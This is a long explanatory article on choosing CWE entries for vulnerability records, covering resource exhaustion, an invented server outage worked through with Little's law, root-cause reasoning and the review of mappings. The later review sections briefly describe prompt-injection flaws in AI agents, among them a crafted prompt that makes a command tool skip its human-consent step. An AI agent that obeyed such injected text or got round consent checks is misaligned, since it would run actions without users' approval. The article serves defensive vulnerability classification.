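A more serious difficulty is that CWE-770 covers a "reusable resource", and money, unlike memory, doesn't become available again when a request ends. The broader CWE-400 doesn't have this restriction, and two of its children concern resources that a product can use up permanently. CWE-920 covers power, which matters most for devices with batteries, and CWE-1246 covers memory that wears out after a limited number of writes. A budget resembles both, but CWE has no similar entry for money.

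CWE-770 is still the best choice in most cases. The application allocates model calls on a customer's behalf, each call uses processor time that someone else can use afterward, and the operator loses money as a result. A mapper who finds this reading strained can consider CWE-799, whose listed consequences included "other" effects as of version 4.20. One of its examples is an online shop that did not limit requests for the same coupon, a mistake that can lose the shop money while its website works normally.

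An unexpectedly large bill may come from an ordinary bug rather than a security problem if a customer uses their own account to give an agent an impossible task and nobody else can trigger or prolong the run. The developer can still use CWE-770 to describe the mistake in a bug tracker, but a CVE record would be harder to justify.

A budget can also turn a cost problem into an outage. If all customers share a limit of $1,000 a day, six runs of 200 steps use it up at the uncached price, and everyone else loses access until the next day. Separate budgets for each customer prevent this. MITRE also suggests reserving the last part of a resource for privileged users, but acknowledges that an attacker could still affect others.

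### Unbounded Consumption and Cost Harvesting

In its 2025 list of risks for language model applications, OWASP puts outages and large bills under one heading, Unbounded Consumption. The heading covers applications that let users run the model excessively and without control. It also includes model extraction, in which someone trains a copy of a model on many of its answers. The previous edition had separate headings for denial of service and model theft. OWASP's list for agentic applications, published in December 2025, has no heading devoted to consumption.

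Combining these risks makes sense for an operator, because usage limits help against all of them. But one risk heading can cover several developer mistakes, and a mapper can't tell from OWASP's reference to CWE-400 which one occurred. Anyone who copies that number into a vulnerability record will also be using a discouraged entry.

ATLAS divides the same subject by what the attacker does. In its Cost Harvesting technique, an attacker sends useless queries, or queries that need a lot of computation, to raise the victim's running costs. ATLAS has separate techniques for denying service and for extracting a model. OWASP's single heading can cover all four events in the next table.

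| Event | ATLAS technique | CWE entry to consider |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gives an agent endless work, and the bill rises | Cost Harvesting | CWE-770 |
| An attacker sends so many requests that the service stops | Denial of AI Service | CWE-770 or CWE-410, depending on the missing control |
| A competitor collects answers to copy the model | Extract AI Model | CWE-799 if the operator failed to enforce a query limit |
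| An agent repeats a failed call by accident | None, because nobody is attacking | CWE-770 |

Model extraction is the clearest example of why CWE-400 does not cover everything under this heading. A competitor copying a model may pay for every query and send them slowly enough that the server never runs short of any resource, yet the operator still loses control of something valuable. If the API returned more detail than customers needed, such as exact token probabilities, CWE-202 is another candidate, because it covers sensitive information that someone can infer from permitted queries. If the API returned only ordinary answers and enforced its limits, the copying may not involve any weakness that CWE describes.

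## Naming a root cause when several faults combine

Some outages happen only when several faults occur together, and each fault can fall under a different CWE entry. Investigators may then agree on all the facts but disagree about which entry to record. The incident below is invented and uses round figures so that readers can check each step.

### An invented incident

A company offers a language model to many customers through a server program called ExampleServe. The service has 400 request slots, and each running request produces 50 tokens a second.

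Normal traffic is 20 requests a second. The average reply has 500 tokens, so a request takes ten seconds. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the average number of requests in progress:

`requests in progress = arrival rate × time each request takes`

Here that is 20 × 10 = 200. The law covers only averages, but if requests arrive independently, the actual number will usually be between about 170 and 230, so a pool of 400 slots looks ample.

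One customer then starts uploading delivery notes with long columns of zeros. The model copies the zeros, keeps adding more, and reaches the output cap of 32,000 tokens after 640 seconds. One of these notes arrives every ten seconds, so they should need 640 / 10 = 64 slots, which the service could handle.

But the customer's program waits 60 seconds for a reply before retrying, up to three times, and ExampleServe keeps running the abandoned requests. Each note therefore leads to four 640-second requests, and the notes need 0.1 × 4 × 640 = 256 slots. With normal traffic the total is 456, and the service stalls.

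The slots fill up just under ten minutes after the first note, before the first long reply has finished. New requests wait in a queue, and a few minutes later other customers' programs also start to time out and retry. If every ordinary request times out and runs four times, ordinary traffic alone needs 20 × 4 × 10 = 800 slots. By then, blocking the delivery notes no longer ends the outage, so the operator has to clear the queue.

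The software's history also matters for the record. Before version 3.2, ExampleServe had no way to limit the slots that one customer could hold. According to its manual, the server ends a request when the client disconnects, and it did so until a rewrite in version 3.0. On the night of the outage, the operator lowered the output cap to 4,000 tokens. Two weeks later the developers released version 3.2, which limits each customer to 20 slots but does not fix how the server handles disconnections.

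### Five changes that would each have prevented it

The table applies Little's law to five changes, each made on its own. The third column gives the rate of delivery notes at which the service would run out of slots.

| Change | Slots needed, with normal traffic | Notes per second that would fill every slot | Candidate entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 + 200 = 456 | 0.08 | |
| Output cap of 4,000 tokens | 32 + 200 = 232 | 0.6 | CWE-770, but doubtful |
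| Cancel abandoned requests | 24 + 200 = 224 | 0.8 | CWE-772 |
| At most 20 slots per customer | 20 + 200 = 220 | No rate, if one customer sends them all | CWE-770 |
| 800 slots | 256 + 200 = 456 | 0.23 | CWE-410, but doubtful |
| The model stops after 500 tokens | 1 + 200 = 201 | 20 | None |

CWE-770, on missing limits, is a doubtful fit for the output cap because the server enforced a cap, although the operator had set it high. CWE-410, on pools too small for peak demand, is doubtful because the pool was twice the size that normal traffic needed. CWE-772, on resources that a program fails to release, fits the abandoned requests well because a slot has no further use once nobody is waiting for the reply. CWE-1434, on insecure inference settings, does not apply to the model's failure to stop because the model was running at its publisher's recommended settings.

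Some of the five changes are better than others. Doubling the slots is probably the most expensive, and the service would stall again if the notes arrived two and a half times as often. The customer limit protects everyone else however fast the notes arrive, but the notes would fill that customer's own 20 slots and most of its other requests would fail.

Only the last change gets the customer an answer. Even with the lower cap, a reply takes 80 seconds, and the program times out after 60. The model's behaviour would therefore need attention even if the outage had never happened.

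### Why logic does not pick one cause

Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which a condition is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. All five conditions pass this test. So do the retries, because without them the total would have been 264 slots. The delivery notes and the normal traffic also pass, though nobody made a mistake in either.

*Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, proposes a finer measure that might separate the faults. It defines a condition's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that condition. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change before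 any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

In the ExampleServe outage, *k* is 0 for all five conditions in the table, so the measure gives each the same value, 1.

The tie depends on the traffic. Suppose the notes had arrived four times as often. They would have needed 1,024 slots, or 1,224 with normal traffic, so a pool of 800 would not have been enough. Stopping the retries alone would not have been enough either, because the total would still have been 456. The two changes together would have prevented the outage, so the pool and the retries would each have a responsibility of 1/2, while the other four conditions would stay at 1.

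This result is sensible for working out which repairs would have worked that day, but less useful for choosing a CWE entry, because the mistakes in ExampleServe do not change when one customer sends more delivery notes. The responsibility values also depend on which alternatives the investigator considers. A pool of 1,600 slots would have prevented even the heavier outage, so comparing 400 slots with 1,600 gives the pool a responsibility of 1 again.

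Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility someone could have expected to bear given what they knew beforehand. This definition is closer to how people judge engineers. An operator who had read the manual would have expected the delivery notes to take up 24 slots, not 256, and would have had good reason to think 400 was plenty.

### Cook's objection to root causes

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other hazardous work, thought it was a mistake to search for a root cause. In his 1998 essay *How Complex Systems Fail*, he argued that serious accidents need several contributors, none sufficient alone. In his view, people single out one of them because they want something specific to blame, and the choice reflects little technical understanding of the failure.

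The invented outage fits his description well. ExampleServe ran with a high cap, no customer limit and faulty handling of disconnections, and nobody noticed these problems until the delivery notes arrived. Someone who read only "the server failed to cancel abandoned requests" would not learn about the retries or the missing limit, and might believe that one repair had made the service safe.

A vulnerability record serves a different purpose from an accident report. People read a vulnerability record to learn whether they are affected and what to repair, and other developers read it to learn which mistake to look for in their own code. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* says root causes are valuable because identifying them directs money and effort to mistakes that developers can eliminate. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching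 one bug* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, explains that CWE is meant to get teams to focus on what made the bad outcome possible.

A CWE classification doesn't require a single cause. MITRE refers to the "underlying cause(s)" of a vulnerability and defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses. A "root cause" in this limited sense is any avoidable developer mistake that contributed to the outcome. Cook's objection still fully applies to the company's internal review, which should cover all five conditions and the retries.

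### Chains and composites

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* calls the first weakness in a chain "primary" and describes it as the root cause. It calls a later weakness "resultant" because attackers can reach it only after exploiting an earlier one.

The Python image library described earlier, which MITRE also lists on the page for CWE-400, is a good example. The missing limit on colour bands (CWE-1284) is the primary weakness, and it could lead to either of two resultant ones. Hypothetical figures show how. Take an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with one byte per pixel in each band:

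- If the library calculates sizes with 64-bit numbers, a file that declares 10,000 bands makes it reserve 10 gigabytes. This is excessive memory allocation, CWE-789.
- If it uses 32-bit numbers, a file that declares 4,295 bands needs 4,295,000,000 bytes, just above the largest number that fits. The result wraps around to 32,704, so the library reserves about 33 kilobytes for more than 4 gigabytes of data. This is integer overflow, CWE-190.

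Checking the number of bands prevents both the overflow and the memory problem. A developer who treats the overflow as the cause might only switch to 64-bit numbers, and would then have the memory problem instead. In a chain like this one, the primary weakness is the best entry to record.

MITRE's *Chains and Composites* lists the links between weaknesses that the catalogue recognizes. Several concern resource consumption: CWE-606 can lead to CWE-834, CWE-1284 to CWE-789, and CWE-410 to CWE-400. The list does not link CWE-770, CWE-772 and CWE-410 to one another, but it is incomplete. It also has no link for CWE-1427, although MITRE describes published flaws in which prompt injection led to request forgery or code injection.

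The chain from integer overflow to buffer overflow is CWE-680, the number in MITRE's list of named chains. MITRE mistakenly gives it as CWE-690 in the introduction to that list and as CWE-691 in one glossary entry.

A composite is a combination of weaknesses that must all be present at once. MITRE's example is symbolic link following (CWE-61), where an attacker replaces a file that a program writes to with a link to a more important file. The attack requires a predictable file name, loose permissions and a delay between when the program checks the file and when it uses it. Developers can prevent the attack by removing any one of these conditions.

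The ExampleServe outage resembles a composite more than a chain, because the missing customer limit did not cause the server to ignore disconnections, and either fault could exist without the other. But MITRE lists only four composites, and none covers resource exhaustion, so a mapper has no single CWE number for the two faults together.

MITRE does not always keep the two ideas apart. Its *CVE → CWE Mapping Guidance* describes a product that never checked whether a user was allowed to open a file and also numbered its files in sequence, so anyone could guess the next number. The guidance calls this "a combination" and maps it to both CWE-862 and CWE-340, but then labels the result a chain, even though guessable numbers do not cause a missing permission check. The case is still a useful precedent for listing both entries when two independent mistakes make an attack easy.

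### NIST's Bugs Framework

NIST has developed a stricter way to describe how one fault leads to another, which Bojanova (2024) sets out in *Bugs Framework (BF)*. According to Inside Cybersecurity, NIST objects that CWE and CVE lack a strict method for "backward root cause identification from a security failure".

NIST's *BF Software Security Concepts* describes a vulnerability as a chain of weaknesses linked by cause and effect. Each weakness consists of a bug or a fault, an operation, and an error. A bug is a defect in the operation's code or specification. A fault is a bad input, such as a wrong size or address, to an operation that may itself be sound. The error from one weakness becomes the fault in the next.

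The overflow in the image library breaks down roughly as follows:

| Step | Bug or fault | Operation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bug: the code has no limit on the number of bands | Check the file | An excessive number passes |
| 2 | Fault: the excessive number | Calculate the image's size | The size wraps around to 32,704 |
| 3 | Fault: the wrong size | Reserve memory | The space is too small for the image |

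Only the first row contains a bug, so the framework identifies exactly what to fix. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2011-4097* applies the same reasoning to a flaw in the Linux code that chooses which program to stop when memory runs out. A variable's type was too small for the numbers it had to hold, which made a later calculation go wrong. NIST calls such a code bug "a first cause" and says developers must fix it to resolve the vulnerability.

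The root cause is less definite when chains meet. NIST's *BF Vulnerability State Model* notes that several vulnerabilities must sometimes converge before an attack does any harm, and that developers then have to fix the bug in at least one of the chains. In ExampleServe, one chain starts with a code bug, which is the failure to pass a disconnection on to the scheduler. Another starts with a specification bug, because the designers never asked for a customer limit. Both chains end with full slots. The framework separates the two bugs, and under it fixing one would be enough, but it doesn't specify which one to fix.

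The model's endless zeros are harder to classify. The decoding loop worked as intended, so it contains no code bug. An investigator could treat the model's weights as faulty data, but the framework would then require an earlier bug that made them faulty, and nobody could identify one.

### Four ways to choose an entry

Mappers who have to settle on something generally look at the patch, at what each component was supposed to do, or at which fault came first. Otherwise they list several entries. Applied to ExampleServe, these methods disagree:

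| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the patch | CWE-770, because version 3.2 adds a customer limit |
| Find the broken promise | CWE-772, because the manual says that the server ends abandoned requests |
| Take the earliest fault | No entry if "earliest" refers to the order of events, or CWE-770 if it refers to when the fault entered the product |
| List several entries | CWE-770 and CWE-772 |

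**The patch** is the easiest evidence to check, and often the only evidence outsiders have. But developers choose patches partly for convenience. If they had repaired the handling of disconnections first, the same outage would have been classified as CWE-772. If the operator had bought more processors and left the software alone, a mapper might have chosen CWE-410. The operator lowered the output cap on the night of the outage because it was the quickest setting to change, so that change would be an even worse guide to the root cause.

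**The broken promise** has some support in MITRE's notes on CWE-400, which concern products that are "expected to track and restrict" their consumption. A manual is good evidence of what a product is expected to do. This method also explains why other people's decisions, such as the operator's choice of 400 slots, were reasonable. Its weakness is that it favors products with vague documentation. If disconnections had not been covered in the manual, ExampleServe would have broken no explicit promise, even though the slots would have filled just as fast. A mapper can partly correct for this by considering what users of similar software would expect.

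Choosing **the earliest fault** as the root cause works well for the image library, where each step causes the next. In the outage, the first thing to go wrong was the model's reply, which has no CWE entry. The first fault to enter the product was the missing customer limit, present since version 1.0. Neither caused the server to ignore disconnections, so the order of the faults doesn't show which matters more.

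**Listing several entries** avoids a forced choice and is the most accurate method when the mistakes are independent. In *Chains and Composites*, MITRE observes that one code scanner may report the primary part of a chain and another the resultant part, and that both are correct. The main danger is careless listing, because bare CWE numbers don't show whether the entries form a chain, a composite or two analysts' competing opinions. The description has to explain how they relate.

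Long lists of entries also distort statistics, because MITRE counts every entry in a record when it calculates the Top 25. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes an organisation with 1,884 records in the data that often listed a correct narrow entry together with its broader parent. This inflated the parents' counts so much that MITRE removed the parent entries. Listing too few entries can also affect the ranking. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) suggests that CWE-20 and two other entries may have moved down that year because few issuers analysed chains.

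A mapper can use a simple rule: list two entries only if they describe different mistakes. CWE-770 and CWE-772 meet this condition in the ExampleServe case, but CWE-770 and CWE-400 would not, because CWE-400 is only a broader description of the same mistake.

### Wording for the record

If the record has room for only one CWE number, analysts can break a remaining tie by making each repair on its own and checking whether a hostile customer could still stop the service, for example by requesting very long replies and keeping every connection open.

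Only the customer limit works against this attacker, who would need more than ten accounts to get around it. Cancelling abandoned requests does not help, because the attacker abandons none, and correcting the model's behaviour on delivery notes makes no difference. One long request every three seconds takes up 213 slots, which is enough to fill the service when added to normal traffic. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the attacker needs about three requests a second, which is still easy to send. With 800 slots, one long request a second is enough.

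CWE-770 is therefore the best single entry for this vulnerability. The patch method leads to the same entry, but only because the developers happened to fix the more serious fault first.

The choice of root cause also affects which versions the record lists. A mapper who blamed the handling of disconnections would list only version 3.0 and later, because the rewrite in 3.0 introduced that fault. Users of version 2.4 would believe they were safe, even though a hostile customer could fill their slots too. With CWE-770 as the main entry, the record covers every version before 3.2.

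A good description for the invented record might read:

> ExampleServe before 3.2 does not limit how many request slots one customer can hold (CWE-770). A customer can fill every slot with long requests and prevent others from using the service. Since version 3.0, the server also keeps running requests after the client disconnects (CWE-772). In 3.0 and 3.1, clients that time out and retry can therefore cause the same outage by accident. Version 3.2 limits each customer to 20 slots but does not cancel abandoned requests.

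The first sentence identifies a mistake that developers can look for in other software. The description mentions the outage only as a consequence, and it lets users of 3.2 know that one fault remains. It omits the pool size and the output cap because those were the operator's settings in one installation.

The developers should still open a ticket under CWE-772 for the abandoned requests, which waste processor time even when they can no longer harm other customers. The delivery notes need a separate ticket with a sample file and no CWE number. That ticket should probably go to the team that chooses or trains the model.

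## Checking a finished mapping

A reviewer may be the mapper's colleague, an analyst at another organisation, or a customer deciding how far to trust a vulnerability record. Five questions catch most errors:

1. Does the entry describe a developer's mistake, and not an attack or an impact?
2. Does MITRE allow mappers to use it?
3. Does a more specific entry below it fit the facts?
4. Would the repair that the entry suggests have prevented the failure?
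5. Does the record state the component, the model version, the settings and how often the failure occurs?

The first three usually take minutes, because they need only the record and the CWE website. The fourth may need the patch, and the fifth may need new tests.

### Mistake, label and level

Reading only the description, without the CWE number, helps answer the first question. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34496* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces a description that fails this test: "Cwe-269 vulnerability in Johnson Controls victor Web on Windows allows capec-233." CWE-269 is Improper Privilege Management, and number 233 in CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, is privilege escalation. The sentence therefore means that bad handling of privileges lets someone gain privileges, and a reviewer can't tell from it what the developers did wrong.

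CIRCL's *CVE-2026-3449 (GCVE-0-2026-3449)* (2026), which covers a flaw in a small JavaScript package, has a much better description. When a program cancels an operation, the package never marks the operation as finished, so any code waiting for the result hangs forever. The description mentions stalled requests only at the end, as a consequence.

The second question is easy to answer from the mapping notes, but old records need particular care. From 2008 to 2016, the NVD chose from a short list of CWE numbers that included CWE-399, Resource Management Errors, which is a grouping. An analyst who copies CWE-399 from an old record into a new one is using a grouping as if it were a weakness. A grouping's page lists its members and has no examples of faulty code.

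For the third question, the reviewer should read the entries one level below the chosen one. GCVE's *CWE-400 Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* includes a 2021 flaw in Dell's PowerScale storage software, where an error made a network service loop and use up processor time. The record lists CWE-400 and CWE-834, which are both discouraged, and no specific entry. If the loop could never end, CWE-835 would have been better than either.

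Sometimes a record has too little detail to support a narrower choice. GCVE (2024) reproduces a CWE-20 record for another Johnson Controls product, whose web interface "will accept characters unrelated to the expected input". The record's title mentions a log filter, but CISA rated the technical impact as total, which suggests that the characters did more than disrupt a log search. CWE-78 would fit if they reached a system command, and CWE-89 if they reached a database query. A reviewer who can't find out should ask the issuer rather than guess, because a specific guess misleads readers more than a general entry does.

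### The repair that an entry suggests

An entry can pass the first three checks and still lead developers to the wrong repair. CVE-2024-6427, which GCVE also lists under CWE-400, affects the factory software MESbook. An attacker put JavaScript into one of its parameters, and the script made the application send requests to itself in a loop. The record adds CWE-770, a specific entry that MITRE allows. But limiting requests would stop only this script, and the attacker could write another. The developers needed to neutralize the parameter, so an injection entry, probably CWE-79, describes the mistake better.

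The same question is useful for agents. GCVE's *CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes CVE-2026-18733, a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. One of these tools runs system commands, normally after asking a person for consent. Before version 0.8.0, a crafted prompt could set the parameter `non_interactive` to true, which made the tool run the command without asking.

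Amazon mapped this to CWE-1427. Careful prompt construction would make the attack less likely, but taking the consent setting out of the model's control would stop it however the attacker worded the prompt. CWE-807, Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision, closely describes the mistake of leaving that setting under the model's control. The record links to the release notes for 0.8.0, so a reviewer can check which fix Amazon chose.

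CWE-1427 is a better fit for CVE-2026-54140, a flaw in the desktop assistant OpenHuman. According to vuln.today's *CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the assistant copied the names and descriptions of outside tools into its prompt unchanged. Its injection detector checked only the user's messages. The patch cleans and validates the tool descriptions, which is where CWE-1427 suggests making the repair, although cleaning can't remove every instruction in plain language.

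### What the record should state

The Windsurf record, on the editor that followed instructions in a file name, nearly passes the fifth check. Tenable gives the product version (1.10.7), the mode (Write) and the model (SWE-1), but not the share of attempts that succeeded. A tester who tries the attack five times without success therefore can't tell whether the flaw is gone.

Even basic facts can conflict within a record. CVE-2026-4399, a record for 1millionbot's Millie chatbot, lists version 3.6.0 as both affected and fixed. Salesforce's description of CVE-2025-64318 covers all versions of Anypoint Code Builder before 1.12.1, but the product identifier that scanning tools read covers only those before 1.11.6. A customer with version 1.12.0 who relies on such a tool may get no warning.

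Model versions are harder to identify than software versions because providers often replace a model's weights without changing its name. The record should therefore give the dated version, if there is one, and the date of the test. The settings should include the temperature, the output cap and the tools available to the model.

### Failures that appear in some runs

One test before a patch and one after it are often enough to check the fix for a path traversal flaw, because the same request gives the same result each time. But a model may fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same prompt. If it fails in 2% of runs, the chance of 50 clean runs in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a developer who changes nothing and then runs 50 tests has about a 36% chance of concluding that the fault is gone.

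| True failure rate | Chance that 50 trials are all clean | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

The record should give the number of failures and the number of trials, not just a rate, for example "4 failures in 200 runs, same file and question, new conversation each time". One failure in 50 runs and 20 failures in 1,000 are both a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 11% in the first case and about 1.2% to 3.1% in the second.

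The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. At a temperature of zero, 50 runs of one prompt may be little more than copies of a single trial. Running 50 different prompts once each instead measures how common the failure is across that set of prompts.

A low success rate doesn't make a flaw harmless, because an attacker can keep trying. vuln.today lists the model's unpredictable compliance as one practical limit on exploiting another OpenHuman flaw, CVE-2026-54142. But OpenHuman's background agents run every 20 minutes by default, so an attacker may get many tries in a day.

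### Numbers that appear to be wrong

vuln.today's CWE-1427 list also includes CVE-2026-106020, a flaw in a Johnson Controls installer for building equipment. According to vuln.today, someone who already has high privileges on the computer can make the software load a hostile file ahead of the legitimate one. Nothing in the summary involves a language model. CWE-427, Uncontrolled Search Path Element, covers this mistake, and its number differs from 1427 by a single digit.

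Johnson Controls has mapped a similar flaw to the expected number, CWE-427, in the CVE Program's *AC2000 Uncontrolled Search Path Element* (2026). The company also sometimes publishes CWE numbers without their names, as in its victor Web description, so a mistyped digit is easy to miss. But vuln.today is a secondary source and may have introduced the error, so a reviewer should check the CVE record before blaming the issuer.

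Confusion between similar numbers can't explain every apparent misfiling. GCVE (2026) reproduces the record for CVE-2026-26339, a flaw in Hyland's document conversion service. The record's title and description both call the flaw argument injection (CWE-88), in which an attacker adds options to a command, but the record lists CWE-918, server-side request forgery. Request forgery might be a step in the attack, though the description doesn't mention it, or someone may have copied the number from another record. Software that only checks whether a CWE number matches its name wouldn't flag this record, because "CWE-918" and "Server-Side Request Forgery" do match.

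### How often issuers and reviewers disagree

In the largest recent review, organised for the 2025 Top 25, MITRE scanned 39,080 CVE records and flagged 9,468 of them (24%). It flagged a record if the CWE entry was too abstract or often misused, or if keywords in the description suggested a different entry. MITRE calls choosing an abstract entry "a common mistake". The review doesn't give a disagreement rate, and the 24% isn't an error rate because some flagged mappings were correct and some wrong ones had no telltale keyword.

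MITRE then asked the 281 issuers to review their flagged mappings. Of these, 170 replied, covering 2,459 records. MITRE reports that they were "either correcting or confirming" the mappings but doesn't say how many they corrected, so issuers could have corrected up to 26% of the flagged records. MITRE also reviewed the 1,884 records of one large issuer and 738 that it had published itself as an issuer of last resort. That leaves roughly 4,400 flagged records with no reported review.

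Broad entries do seem to be losing ground. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) compares the labels of the entries in two successive lists:

| Label | Share of Top 25 mappings, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 82.33% | 79.19% |
| Allowed-with-review | 7.48% | 15.40% |
| Discouraged | 10.19% | 5.42% |

MITRE considers the fall in discouraged mappings a marked improvement, but the share of fully allowed entries also fell. The percentages cover only the 25 entries on each list. CWE-400 dropped from 24th place to 32nd, according to MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp"* (2026), so its mappings no longer count towards the discouraged share, even though issuers still make them.

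The counting method changed as well. Until 2025, MITRE converted every mapping to one of 130 entries, often replacing a narrow entry with a broader one. MITRE reports that the share of discouraged mappings fell even under the old method, so part of the improvement is probably real. Issuers also supplied a CWE number for 67% of the records in the 2025 data, up from 53% a year earlier.

### Language models as mappers

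For the 2025 list, MITRE also ran every flagged record through a language model tool built by Chris Madden of Yahoo. The tool had access to the whole CWE catalogue and suggested narrower entries for the issuers to consider. MITRE found the suggestions a good starting point in some cases, and noticed that the tool sometimes used details in linked documents that a busy analyst would probably miss. Reviewers did not always accept the suggestions, and MITRE gives no acceptance rate.

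Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University was more cautious in a talk at a July 2026 forum, summarized in the forum notes (CVE Program, 2026). He found that language models are better at recognizing that code is vulnerable than at choosing the exact CWE entry. They may pick the wrong entry from the right family. He concluded that they can narrow the candidates but should not make the final decision. The notes include no accuracy figures.

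His results depend on CWE numbers taken from the NVD, which he acknowledged may contain errors. If 10% of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect mapper would score only 90%, and a model that had learned to repeat analysts' habits could score higher. A reviewer who uses a model should therefore ask it for several candidates, each with the line of the patch that supports it, and apply the same five checks to them as to a colleague's choice.

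### What database counts can show

In early September 2026, GCVE counted 5,973 vulnerabilities under CWE-400 (resource exhaustion). Its list for CWE-1427 (prompt injection) had 19, the newest dated 3 August 2026. The ratio of more than 300 to 1 isn't a measure of how much more common resource exhaustion is. CWE-400 applies to all software and has been in the catalogue for most of its 20 years, while CWE-1427 applies only to products with a language model and dates from November 2024, when MITRE added it. Many issuers also choose CWE-400 because a flaw causes an outage, as happened with MESbook, and file prompt injection under other entries.

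Duplicates can raise a total further if a database counts both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory for the same flaw. GCVE collects both, and its CWE-400 list includes advisories that are just aliases for CVE records, such as the one on Apache MXNet.

Two databases can also list different vulnerabilities under the same CWE entry. The vuln.today database lists 17 under CWE-1427, fewer than GCVE, but seven of them are newer than any on GCVE's list. A single misfiled record, such as CVE-2026-106020, makes up about 6% of a total this small.

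Counting rules can change the totals even when the records stay the same. MITRE counted 219 records for CWE-269 in the 2025 data, but would have counted 633 if it had included the narrower entries below CWE-269, as it did in earlier years. CWE-770 entered the Top 25 in last place that year, as SecurityWeek reported, while CWE-400 dropped out. Some issuers may have switched from CWE-400 to CWE-770, but the new counting method could explain part of the change.

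Growth in the number of records over time is just as hard to interpret. At the forum in July 2026, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the rising number of CVE records partly reflects more organisations reporting flaws. Participants also described a sharp increase in reports produced with AI, many of them duplicates or false alarms. The number of CWE-1427 records could therefore double because more people are looking for prompt injection, even if developers were introducing the weakness less often.

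Counts can still show which entries issuers know about, and the records are a good source of examples to compare with a new case. A team that wants to know how often its own product fails has to measure that itself.

Flaws in hosted models may never be counted. When a provider changes a model on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the provider has little practical reason to publish a record. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat the test because the previous version is gone. A flaw in an online service can receive a CVE number, as one in the Millie chatbot did, but Millie had a numbered version, and an outside researcher found the flaw.
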